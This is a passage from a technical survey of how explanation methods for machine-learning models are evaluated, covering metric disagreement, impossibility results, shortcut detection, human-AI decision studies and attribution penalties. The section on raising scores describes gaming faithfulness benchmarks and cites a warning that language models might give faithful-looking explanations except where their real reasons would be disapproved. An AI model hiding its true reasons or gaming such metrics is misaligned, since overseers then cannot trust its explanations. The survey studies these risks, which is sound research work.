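| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.519 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.492 |

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate, and note that the largest model was about 8% more stable than the smallest. Stability fell by only 1.7% between the mildest and the most severe alterations, even though the mildest might add just one random purchase to a history of ten or more. Much of the instability may therefore come from ordinary variation in wording, which a language model can produce even when its input has not changed. Comparing repeated explanations of the same unaltered history would measure this variation.

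Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning. "We chose these shoes because you run" and "We chose these shoes although you do not run" share most of their words but contradict each other about whether the customer runs, while two accurate paraphrases of the same explanation may share very few words.

Even a perfectly stable explanation would reveal little about the recommendation system in this experiment. The prompt contains the customer's history and the item's features, but nothing about how the system chose the item, so the language model can only suggest a plausible reason.

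## How far explanation metrics can be trusted

Explanations usually can't be checked against correct answers the way a model's predictions can. To mark a heat map right or wrong, a tester would need to know how the network reached its output, which is what the heat map is meant to show. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that the metrics have the same problem. Without correct explanations for comparison, nobody can confirm that a score measures faithfulness, so researchers can at most check that the metric behaves consistently.

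In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups aim directly at faithfulness, and eight rest on a single publication each. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. The review uses "continuity" for what many papers call the robustness or stability of explanations, to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. The two can differ, as they did for the diagnosis model, which was not robust even though its explanations were perfectly stable.

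Researchers have four indirect ways to test explanation methods and metrics. They randomize the model, build cases where they know the reasons for the model's output, compare metrics with one another, and alter a metric's inputs to see how its scores change.

### Scrambling the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and computing the explanation again. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. A related test retrains the network on shuffled labels.

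An explanation that never changes does well on stability measures but fails this check. Passing the check doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Suppose a method swaps the weights of the diagnosis model, 2x₁ + 3x₂, and reports 3 for lesion size and 2 for the scanner marker. Its explanation would still change when the model's weights changed, so the method would pass while exaggerating the role of lesion size.

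The result also depends on how the tester compares the two explanations. If scrambling turned the weights from (2, 3) into (−2, −3), the model would reverse every diagnosis. A tester who compared signed attributions would see a complete reversal, but one who compared only their sizes would see no change and would fail a correct method. According to Hedström and colleagues, several independent groups have identified factors that distort this test. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) cites work showing that results vary with the order of scrambling, the similarity measure and how the tester rescales the explanations. Without these details, a list of methods that "failed" is hard to interpret.

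### Benchmarks with known reasons

In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the most common approach, with 119 publications, is to test explanations on data with known answers. These answers often come from people who mark the relevant part of each picture or text. Such benchmarks tend to measure plausibility instead of faithfulness, and an explanation that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well.

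With synthetic data, the designer chooses the rule that produces the answers, but the model may learn a different one. Suppose a designer generates patients for the diagnosis model and records lesion size as the only true reason. For a patient with a lesion size of 0.5 and a marker of +1, lesion size contributes 1 to the model's output and the marker contributes 3. The faithful explanation gives lesion size only 25% of the credit and scores badly, while a false explanation that gives it 100% gets a perfect score.

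*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) measured the plausibility of explanations separately from their faithfulness. It assessed plausibility by comparing explanations with lists of relevant features. For two medical data sets, these lists were based on clinical guidelines.

A stricter benchmark controls the model as well as the data. The tester applies the explanation method to an interpretable model as if it were opaque, then compares the explanation with the model's known computation. Only 12 publications in the review do this. The reference answers are correct, but interpretable models are usually simple, and a method that explains a linear model perfectly may still fail on a neural network.

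### Disagreement between metrics

If several metrics measure faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in a similar order. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods, using photographs, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape). With different models and data sets, this makes 7,560 combinations.

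The table shows how three of the methods ranked on images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. Occlusion hides one patch of the image at a time, and LRP attention traces relevance through the attention layers of a Transformer.

| Metric | Occlusion | LRP attention | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Deletion | 15 | 6 | 16 |
| Insertion | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| ROAD | 8 | 1 | 11 |
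| Infidelity | 14 | 6 | 17 |

All five metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, but a researcher who used only faithfulness correlation would choose occlusion over LRP attention, even though the other four rank LRP attention higher.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether a method's ranks varied less than random ranks would. The ranks of occlusion and three other methods did in only about 27% of cases. Kernel SHAP's ranks did in a large majority of cases, mostly because the metrics consistently ranked it near the bottom.

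Metrics can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The three complexity metrics, which are meant to show whether an explanation is concise, gave almost identical rankings. Yet they rated Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than maps of scattered pixels, which Klein and colleagues found counter-intuitive. All three treat each pixel separately and ignore whether the highlighted pixels are close together, so they probably have the same flaw.

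The best-scoring method can also change with a single metric's settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues scored three methods on handwritten digits with one faithfulness metric and changed only how they replaced deleted pixels. Lower scores are better.

| Replacement for deleted pixels | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

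LRP moved from last place to first when the replacement changed, and both replacements are common in published work. The tester must also choose how many pixels to remove at each step, how to rescale the attributions, and whether to summarise the results as an area or a correlation. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under many reasonable settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, though someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

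How well a ranking carries over to other models is less clear. Klein and colleagues found that rankings were usually similar across data sets and networks with the same type of input, but could change completely between types. On the insertion test, LIME came last of 17 methods for images and first of 14 for point clouds. But even for images, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings often differed between settings. It compared eight methods on six network architectures and four data sets, and rankings stayed very similar only across saved versions of a network from the same training run. A developer can probably reuse a ranking after a little more training, but should repeat the comparison for a new model.

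### Disagreement between explanations

Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls these inconsistencies the "disagreement problem". They affect both the explanations and the metrics used to evaluate them.

Sometimes two explanations disagree and both are correct. Suppose a patient has a lesion size of 2 and a marker of +1. The diagnosis model's gradient is (2, 3), which ranks the marker first. The contributions are 2 × 2 = 4 for lesion size and 3 × 1 = 3 for the marker, which ranks lesion size first. The gradient describes the effect of a one-unit change in each feature, while the contributions divide up the score relative to a patient with zero for both. If the tester measures from a marker of −1 instead of 0, the marker's contribution doubles to 6 and the marker ranks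 first again. A faithfulness score cannot determine which explanation the doctor needs.

Retraining can make explanations disagree even if the explanation method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order, all at once. The proof relies only on the fact that equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. If a scanner's serial number always matched the marker, one training run might produce a model that uses the number and the next a model that uses the marker. Correct explanations of the two models would then have to differ.

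In a survey of 77 public data sets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. The average accurately describes what models trained on these data tend to use, but it may not describe the one model a hospital has bought, which could rely entirely on the serial number.

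### Testing the metrics themselves

Hedström and colleagues built a tool called MetaQuantus to test metrics without an answer key. It makes two kinds of disturbance, either to the input or to the model's weights. A minor disturbance leaves the prediction unchanged, so a good metric should give similar scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. A disruptive one changes the prediction, and the scores should then become clearly different and worse. The overall result is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

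meta-consistency = (scores similar after minor change + ranks unchanged after minor change + scores different after disruption + scores worse after disruption) / 4

No metric came close to 1. Hedström and colleagues ran two series of tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the table shows the results of one series. Pixel flipping is a deletion test.

| | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity |
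|---|---|---|---|
| Scores similar after minor change | 0.515 | 0.497 | 0.454 |
| Ranks unchanged after minor change | 0.719 | 0.329 | 0.921 |
| Scores different after disruption | 1.000 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| Scores worse after disruption | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
| Meta-consistency | 0.774 | 0.490 | 0.600 |

Two of these figures are alarming. The ImageNet tests compared three explanation methods, so a metric that ranked them at random would give a method the same rank about a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation was no more consistent than that after changes too small to affect the prediction. Max-sensitivity, a measure of stability, ranked the methods consistently, but its overall result of 0.600 hides its failure to detect disruption. It rated explanations as worse after disruption in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 45% in the other series.

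Even a high meta-consistency would not prove that a metric measures explanation quality. A "metric" that ignored the explanation and reported the model's confidence in its original answer would do well on MetaQuantus, because small disturbances would barely change its value, every explanation method would get the same score, and disruption would usually lower that score.

A simpler precaution is to score an explanation that is obviously bad. This would have exposed a problem in the audit of malnutrition models in Madagascar by Ralinirina and colleagues. They averaged stability with the following fidelity score to get a "Trust Score":

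fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

They interpret a score near 1 to mean that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. But the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing, so an explanation that highlighted only features the model ignored would get a perfect score. For one model explained with SHAP, the score was 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82 of the 83, so it could not distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

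### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better metrics would not remove every obstacle, because some attributions do not contain the information that people want from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Their theorem concerns a user who sees only a feature's attribution for an input x and wants to know how the model responds when that feature changes near x. For example, the user may ask whether the output would rise or fall. The theorem has these conditions:

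- The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around x, and some baseline inputs have values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
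- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the probabilities of correctly recognising each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all models that fit the description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 1. The user can therefore have no guarantee of doing better than chance.

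A model with only one feature shows why. Suppose lesion size is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the patient, and the doctor wants to know what happens if the lesion grows slightly. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

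The attribution is 1 in all three models, but the score rises in the first, falls in the second and stays the same in the third. Nor does an attribution at or near zero show, in general, that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

To test whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked the guesses by changing the feature and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but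 on images no method was much better than chance.

The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions do identify the behaviour of linear models, including the diagnosis model. Gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently tiny changes. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. If the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature, the user can test n random values within a distance δ to find out whether the output moves by at least ε:

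sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The specificity of this test is 1. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

### Raising a score without better explanations

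There are easier ways for a developer to raise a score on an explanation metric than improving the explanations, and deletion tests are especially vulnerable. For example, subtracting 10(1 − x₂²) from the diagnosis model's output would make it fall by an extra 10 points whenever a tester deleted the marker x₂, without changing any real patient's diagnosis. An explanation that ranks the marker first would then look much better on the test.

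Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did something similar with language models. Their main target was a score called comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

A program wrapped around each model detects whether a text is complete. It passes complete texts to the original model, so the predictions and explanations for them stay the same. If the highlighted words are missing, the program returns a confidence of zero in the original answer. The table shows the effect on film reviews.

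| Explanation | Original score | Score with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly highlighted words scored better with the wrapper than any genuine method did without it. Hsia and colleagues also found a way to game EVAL-X, a benchmark that scores explanations with a separate model trained on incomplete texts. An explanation can score well on EVAL-X by encoding the answer, for instance by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

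This kind of manipulation takes deliberate effort, but ordinary optimisation could have a similar effect. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that language models trained to score well on faithfulness metrics might learn to raise their scores without explaining themselves faithfully. In the worst case, a model's explanations would be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues see a milder version in counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. Developers often search specifically for counterfactuals that are plausible and close to the original input, so high scores on those qualities are weak evidence. An assessor can reduce these risks by choosing the metric and its settings after the developer delivers the model, and by including random explanations in the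 comparison.

### What a score can certify

A faithfulness score can show that the features highlighted by one method affected a model's output more than those highlighted by another or chosen at random. This comparison applies only to the model, set of inputs and way of replacing pixels used in the test. Changing any of these could reverse the result, so they should be reported with the score.

An explanation metric rarely shows that an explanation is good enough to use. Stradiotti and colleagues, who trained a filter to withhold predictions with poor explanations, had no accepted threshold for faithfulness or stability, so they labelled the worst 10% on each measure as low quality. This rule fails the same share of explanations however good or bad the whole set is. The filter separated good explanations from bad ones better than its competitors on all five data sets. But it received the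 faithfulness and stability scores as inputs, and those scores also helped to define the labels, so the result is weak evidence that the scores are right.

Some tests evaluate an explanation method as a whole rather than the individual explanation a user sees. Scrambling a network's weights or retraining it can show that a method tends to be unreliable, but a good result does not guarantee that the heat map for a particular patient is accurate.

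None of these scores is enough to certify a model as robust, since they do not measure how often it will be right under new conditions. When an assessor suspects a specific shortcut, a direct test is more informative than any explanation metric. In the diagnosis model, flipping every patient's marker would reverse the diagnosis for the 69% of patients whose marker outweighs their lesion size. That would prove that the model depends on the marker, regardless of the attribution method used, and an accuracy test at a second hospital would then show how much that dependence reduces accuracy there. Explanations are most useful earlier, when they can help someone notice the marker before anyone suspects it.

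## Whether people can use explanations to catch and repair shortcuts

The diagnosis model from the first section, 2x₁ + 3x₂, is 96.0% accurate at the first hospital, where it was trained, and 65.1% accurate at the second. If an engineer removes the scanner marker (x₂), the model is 84.1% accurate at both. Reading the weights doesn't change the model's outputs, so a readable model makes the same mistakes as an opaque one with the same outputs until someone acts on what they read.

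For an explanation to make this model more robust, it must show the shortcut, a person must notice it, that person must realise that it will fail elsewhere, and the repair must work. The average gain at the second hospital is therefore a product:

expected gain = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(judged unreliable, if noticed) × gain from the repair

Deleting the marker raises accuracy by 19.0 points at the second hospital. If each of the three probabilities is 80%, the expected gain is only 9.7 points, and the gain is zero if people never notice the shortcut. The engineer must also be willing to make the model look worse, because the repair lowers accuracy on every test at the first hospital.

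### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

In the best-known success, researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment reduced their deaths. But a hospital that used the model to send them home would have taken away the care that protected them.

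In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to the pneumonia records and found the same pattern in its asthma term, where a doctor could read it. A test on held-back patients would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive care. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the case as an example of a relationship that fails when the underlying data change.

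Post hoc explanations have had successes too. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images of sick and healthy patients often came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the disease. The networks performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which showed that something was wrong. Heat maps suggested that the networks were relying on clues to the source, because they highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the text markers on the images.

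Explanations can also locate shortcuts in sound. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added coughs to the recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations ranked moments containing a cough above other moments with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cough also had some importance for a model trained on the original recordings, though less than words such as "great".

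Counterfactual explanations can also point to a shortcut. For a model that detects smiles, the change that alters the prediction should affect the mouth. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a change to an unrelated feature may indicate a shortcut. It adds that a counterfactual should ideally change only one concept, because a person who sees several changes cannot tell which one mattered.

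### Noticing a shortcut that nobody suspects

People who plant a cough know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who do not. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took pictures that it had assigned to other classes and added the tag, stripes or blur:

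shortcut score = share of these pictures that the network now assigns to the shortcut's class

Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as shortcut models, and networks below 0.1 for every shortcut and class counted as sound.

The researchers then compared heat maps of pictures containing the tag with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table shows the average similarity for plain gradients, where 1 means identical.

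| Pictures | Shortcut model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it, and for dogs slightly more strongly. Someone who rejected every model whose heat map highlighted the tag would therefore reject many sound ones. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

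Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, sound model | Warned, shortcut model |
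|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut models. People who saw heat maps or concept scores rated them a point lower than sound models, while people who saw only predictions did not. But a median of 3 is the neutral midpoint, and a company could easily release a classifier that its reviewers felt neutral about. Only warned participants who saw concept scores gave a median below 3. These scores measure how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, so somebody must first think of testing for the tag.

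*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well different explanation methods do this. The ratings of 3 show that a method can pass such a comparison and still leave its users unsure.

The difficulty remains even with simple models. In a 2018 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, participants struggled to identify the mistakes of linear models of house prices even when they could see the coefficients. The diagnosis model's shortcut is unusually easy to notice because the model has only two weights, one of them with an obviously non-medical name.

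Software can reduce how much people have to inspect. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that isolates the parts of each recording that explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models caption these parts, and a language model extracts the concepts that recur. An auditor then reads a list of concepts instead of listening to separate recordings. The method reliably uncovered shortcuts in the researchers' tests, such as the use of laughter to predict applause. It probably works less well for shortcuts that are hard to put into words, such as the faint background noise of a particular microphone.

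### Judging whether a feature will fail elsewhere

A person who notices that a model relies on asthma or a scanner marker still has to decide whether that is a fault. For the marker, that depends on how often it will predict correctly at the new hospital, which no explanation of the model can show. Someone who knows that staff at the first hospital send suspected cases to one machine can guess that the pattern will not hold elsewhere. The doctors who questioned the asthma term needed similar knowledge about intensive care.

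Data from the first hospital can at least show how strongly the model depends on the marker. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It looks for examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests, then tests whether the model predicts the suggested label more often in these examples than in those without the cue.

Among 1,000 patients at the first hospital, about 500 are healthy, and about 25 of these have a marker of +1, which wrongly suggests disease. The diagnosis model would classify about 17 of these 25 as ill, compared with only 3 of the other 475 healthy patients. This difference is strong evidence that the model depends on the marker, and finding it requires no heat map.

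The same test would flag lesion size, a legitimate medical feature. The model wrongly diagnoses about 8.7% of healthy patients with above-average lesions and 3.2% of the rest, a difference that would usually be statistically significant with 500 healthy patients. The test can therefore find features the model depends on, but an expert must decide which are shortcuts.

### Decisions on familiar and shifted data

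Doctors usually cannot edit a finished model, but they can overrule its predictions. If explanations helped them recognise bad predictions, doctor and model together could be more robust than the model alone.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports one of the larger tests of this idea, with 1,296 participants for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or what profession a short biography described. The researchers trained linear models without defendants younger than 25 or 26, or without biographies shorter than 281 characters, and used the excluded cases as shifted data. Each participant judged ten cases like the training data and ten shifted cases.

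| Task | People alone, familiar | Model alone, familiar | People alone, shifted | Model alone, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Unaided people also did worse on young defendants, so these cases may be harder to predict, and unfamiliar data may not explain all of the models' drop.

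Some participants saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and watch the prediction change. On familiar cases, people with this help did worse than the model alone in every task. On shifted cases the gap was smaller, but people never significantly outperformed the model. People who had help during the task predicted professions more accurately than unaided people, but help made no significant difference in the two tasks about defendants.

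The interactive explanations did not reduce over-reliance (agreement with wrong predictions). Over-reliance was generally higher among people who saw predictions and explanations during the task than among people who did not. In the release task, people's decisions matched wrong predictions less often on shifted cases, but this was also true of participants who never saw a prediction, so the explanations cannot be the reason. People who used the interactive version to judge defendants still found it more useful.

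This experiment had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues included such a group in a 2021 experiment on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) summarises the result: explanations produced no measurable overall improvement, because they raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

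These opposite effects matter under shift because the AI is wrong more often. Suppose an explanation raises a person's accuracy by a points when the AI is right and lowers it by b points when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p,

net effect of explanations = p·a − (1 − p)·b

The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. At that rate, a 10-point loss in accuracy when the AI is wrong would cancel a 1.9-point gain when it is right. If the AI's accuracy fell to 65% and the gain and loss stayed the same, explanations would lower overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. Explanations that don't change overall accuracy on familiar data could therefore lower it on shifted data.

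*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which re-analyses the 2021 data, shows how much over-reliance can reduce accuracy even when people and AI together outperform either alone. On the law questions, people alone were 58.2% accurate, the AI 65.0%, and people with the AI 69.3%. People with the AI would have reached 85.5% if they had accepted its answer only when it was right. The AI got 23 items wrong across the three tasks, and on all of them people with the AI did worse than people alone. The re-analysis combines the groups with and without explanations, so it cannot show how much of this over-reliance explanations caused.

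Across many studies, explanations add little to people's accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined comparisons involving 7,706 people who received AI predictions with or without explanations. Explanations improved accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform one without them about 52.5% of the time. Excluding studies with a high risk of bias reduced the benefit to 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects. Haag measured only accuracy, so the small average benefit could combine gains when the AI was right with losses when it was wrong.

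Explanations may work better when people find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies and compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. When people received explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies had randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. In the two-hospital example, feedback could plausibly help, since a doctor who soon learned each patient's true diagnosis would see the marker fail repeatedly. If confirmation took months, many patients would be misdiagnosed before the doctor could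 notice.

Results from medicine are mixed. According to MDedge, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that systematically biased models did to clinicians' accuracy. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research from August 2026 in which clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Explanations written by language models increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague explanations more convincing. Humans did better than the AI on images with atypical features or unrelated artefacts, where a model is most likely to need correcting. The findings suggest asking users to commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output.

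Rejecting correct advice can also do harm. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports an experiment in which 125 people looked for bleeding in brain scans. Rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting incorrect advice, and annotations on the scans reduced such rejections. This result favours explanations when the model is usually right. At the second hospital, where the diagnosis model is wrong for more than a third of patients, encouraging doctors to accept its advice could easily do more harm than good.

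### Editing a curve

An additive model is convenient to repair because each feature has its own curve. For the risk of death from pneumonia, the model adds up the curves and converts the sum into a probability:

s = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a patient's other features give s = −2.0, a risk of 11.9%, and asthma contributes −0.7. The model then predicts a risk of 6.3%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which raises this patient's predicted risk to 11.9% and leaves predictions for patients without asthma unchanged. A doctor who believes that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could instead set the term to +0.5, for a risk of 18.2%. Doctors cannot tell from the records which value is right, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Either edit therefore replaces a misleading estimate with a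 doctor's judgement.

Deleting a curve is also less effective when another feature carries the same information. Suppose the hospital also records a scanner serial number that always matches the marker, and the diagnosis model gives each a weight of 1.5, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. Deleting only the marker raises accuracy at the second hospital from 65.1% to 77.9%, not 84.1%. If the engineer then retrains the model at the first hospital, it shifts the marker's full weight to the serial number, and accuracy falls back to about 65%. Engineers should look for related features before deleting one, and test the edited model on data where the shortcut fails.

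### Penalising attributions

A neural network has no curve to delete, but its developers can discourage it from using a feature. A person marks the unwanted features, such as the corner of a picture, and training adds a penalty for attributions on them:

training loss = prediction error + λ × sum of squared attributions on the marked features

In 2017, Andrew Ross and colleagues proposed a version that uses gradients as the attributions. In the diagnosis model, the gradient for the marker is its weight, so a larger λ pushes that weight from 3 towards 0. The table shows the effect, assuming lesion size keeps its weight of 2.

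| Weight of the marker | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.0% | 65.1% |
| 1.5 | 94.2% | 77.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Reducing the weight to 1 gives most of the gain at the second hospital with about a third of the loss at the first. A developer who does not know how the marker will behave elsewhere may therefore prefer a moderate penalty to deletion.

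Experiments with real networks have had less consistent results. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that, on all three of its data sets with shortcuts, training on the correct reasons as well as the correct answers gave higher accuracy than training without explanations or training with a penalty on gradients. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, however, moving importance onto the clothing barely improved accuracy with random shortcuts.

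One possible reason for small gains is that a flexible model can satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. For example, 2x₁ + 3 sin(πx₂/2) gives every real patient the same score as the original diagnosis model, because the sine equals the marker at both of its values, +1 and −1. But the sine curve is flat at both points, so the gradient for the marker is zero for every patient. The penalty is therefore zero and the heat map shows no reliance on the marker, yet accuracy at the second hospital is still 65.1%. Flipping every patient's marker, as in the previous section, would reveal that the model still depends on it.

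Marking unwanted features is also expensive, and Li and colleagues point out that people may disagree about which features a model should use. Their own method penalises inconsistent explanations and doesn't require anyone to mark features. It improved accuracy on camera-trap photographs and raised average accuracy on unfamiliar sets of everyday photographs from 77.5% to 79.5%. On tabular data about urban land, it reduced prediction error by 18.5% in regions outside the training data. The method can remove only shortcuts that vary between the training locations. If every training hospital had sent its suspected cases to one scanner, explanations that highlighted the marker would have been consistent everywhere, and the penalty would not have removed the shortcut.

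## Whether robust training improves explanations

The penalties in the previous section change a model's explanations to try to make the model more robust. Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial perturbations, was designed only to improve robustness, but it also changes a network's gradients. Heat maps made from those gradients often look much clearer to people.

### Training against the worst small change

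Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L low on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has altered every example:

minimum over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], where no δ exceeds a set budget ε

In each training step, the program first searches for a damaging δ, usually by changing the image several times in the direction that raises the loss and pulling it back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

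Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. Large attacks on the adversarially trained networks often produced images that looked like another class. The researchers reasoned that people ignore the small changes an attacker is allowed to make, so a model that learns to ignore them will rely on features closer to those that people use. They called these experiments exploratory.

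Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) gave a more precise account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and most small random changes produce pictures no camera would take. A model that ignores those changes has almost no slope in those directions, so its gradient has to point along directions in which real photographs differ. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks on the basis of this account.

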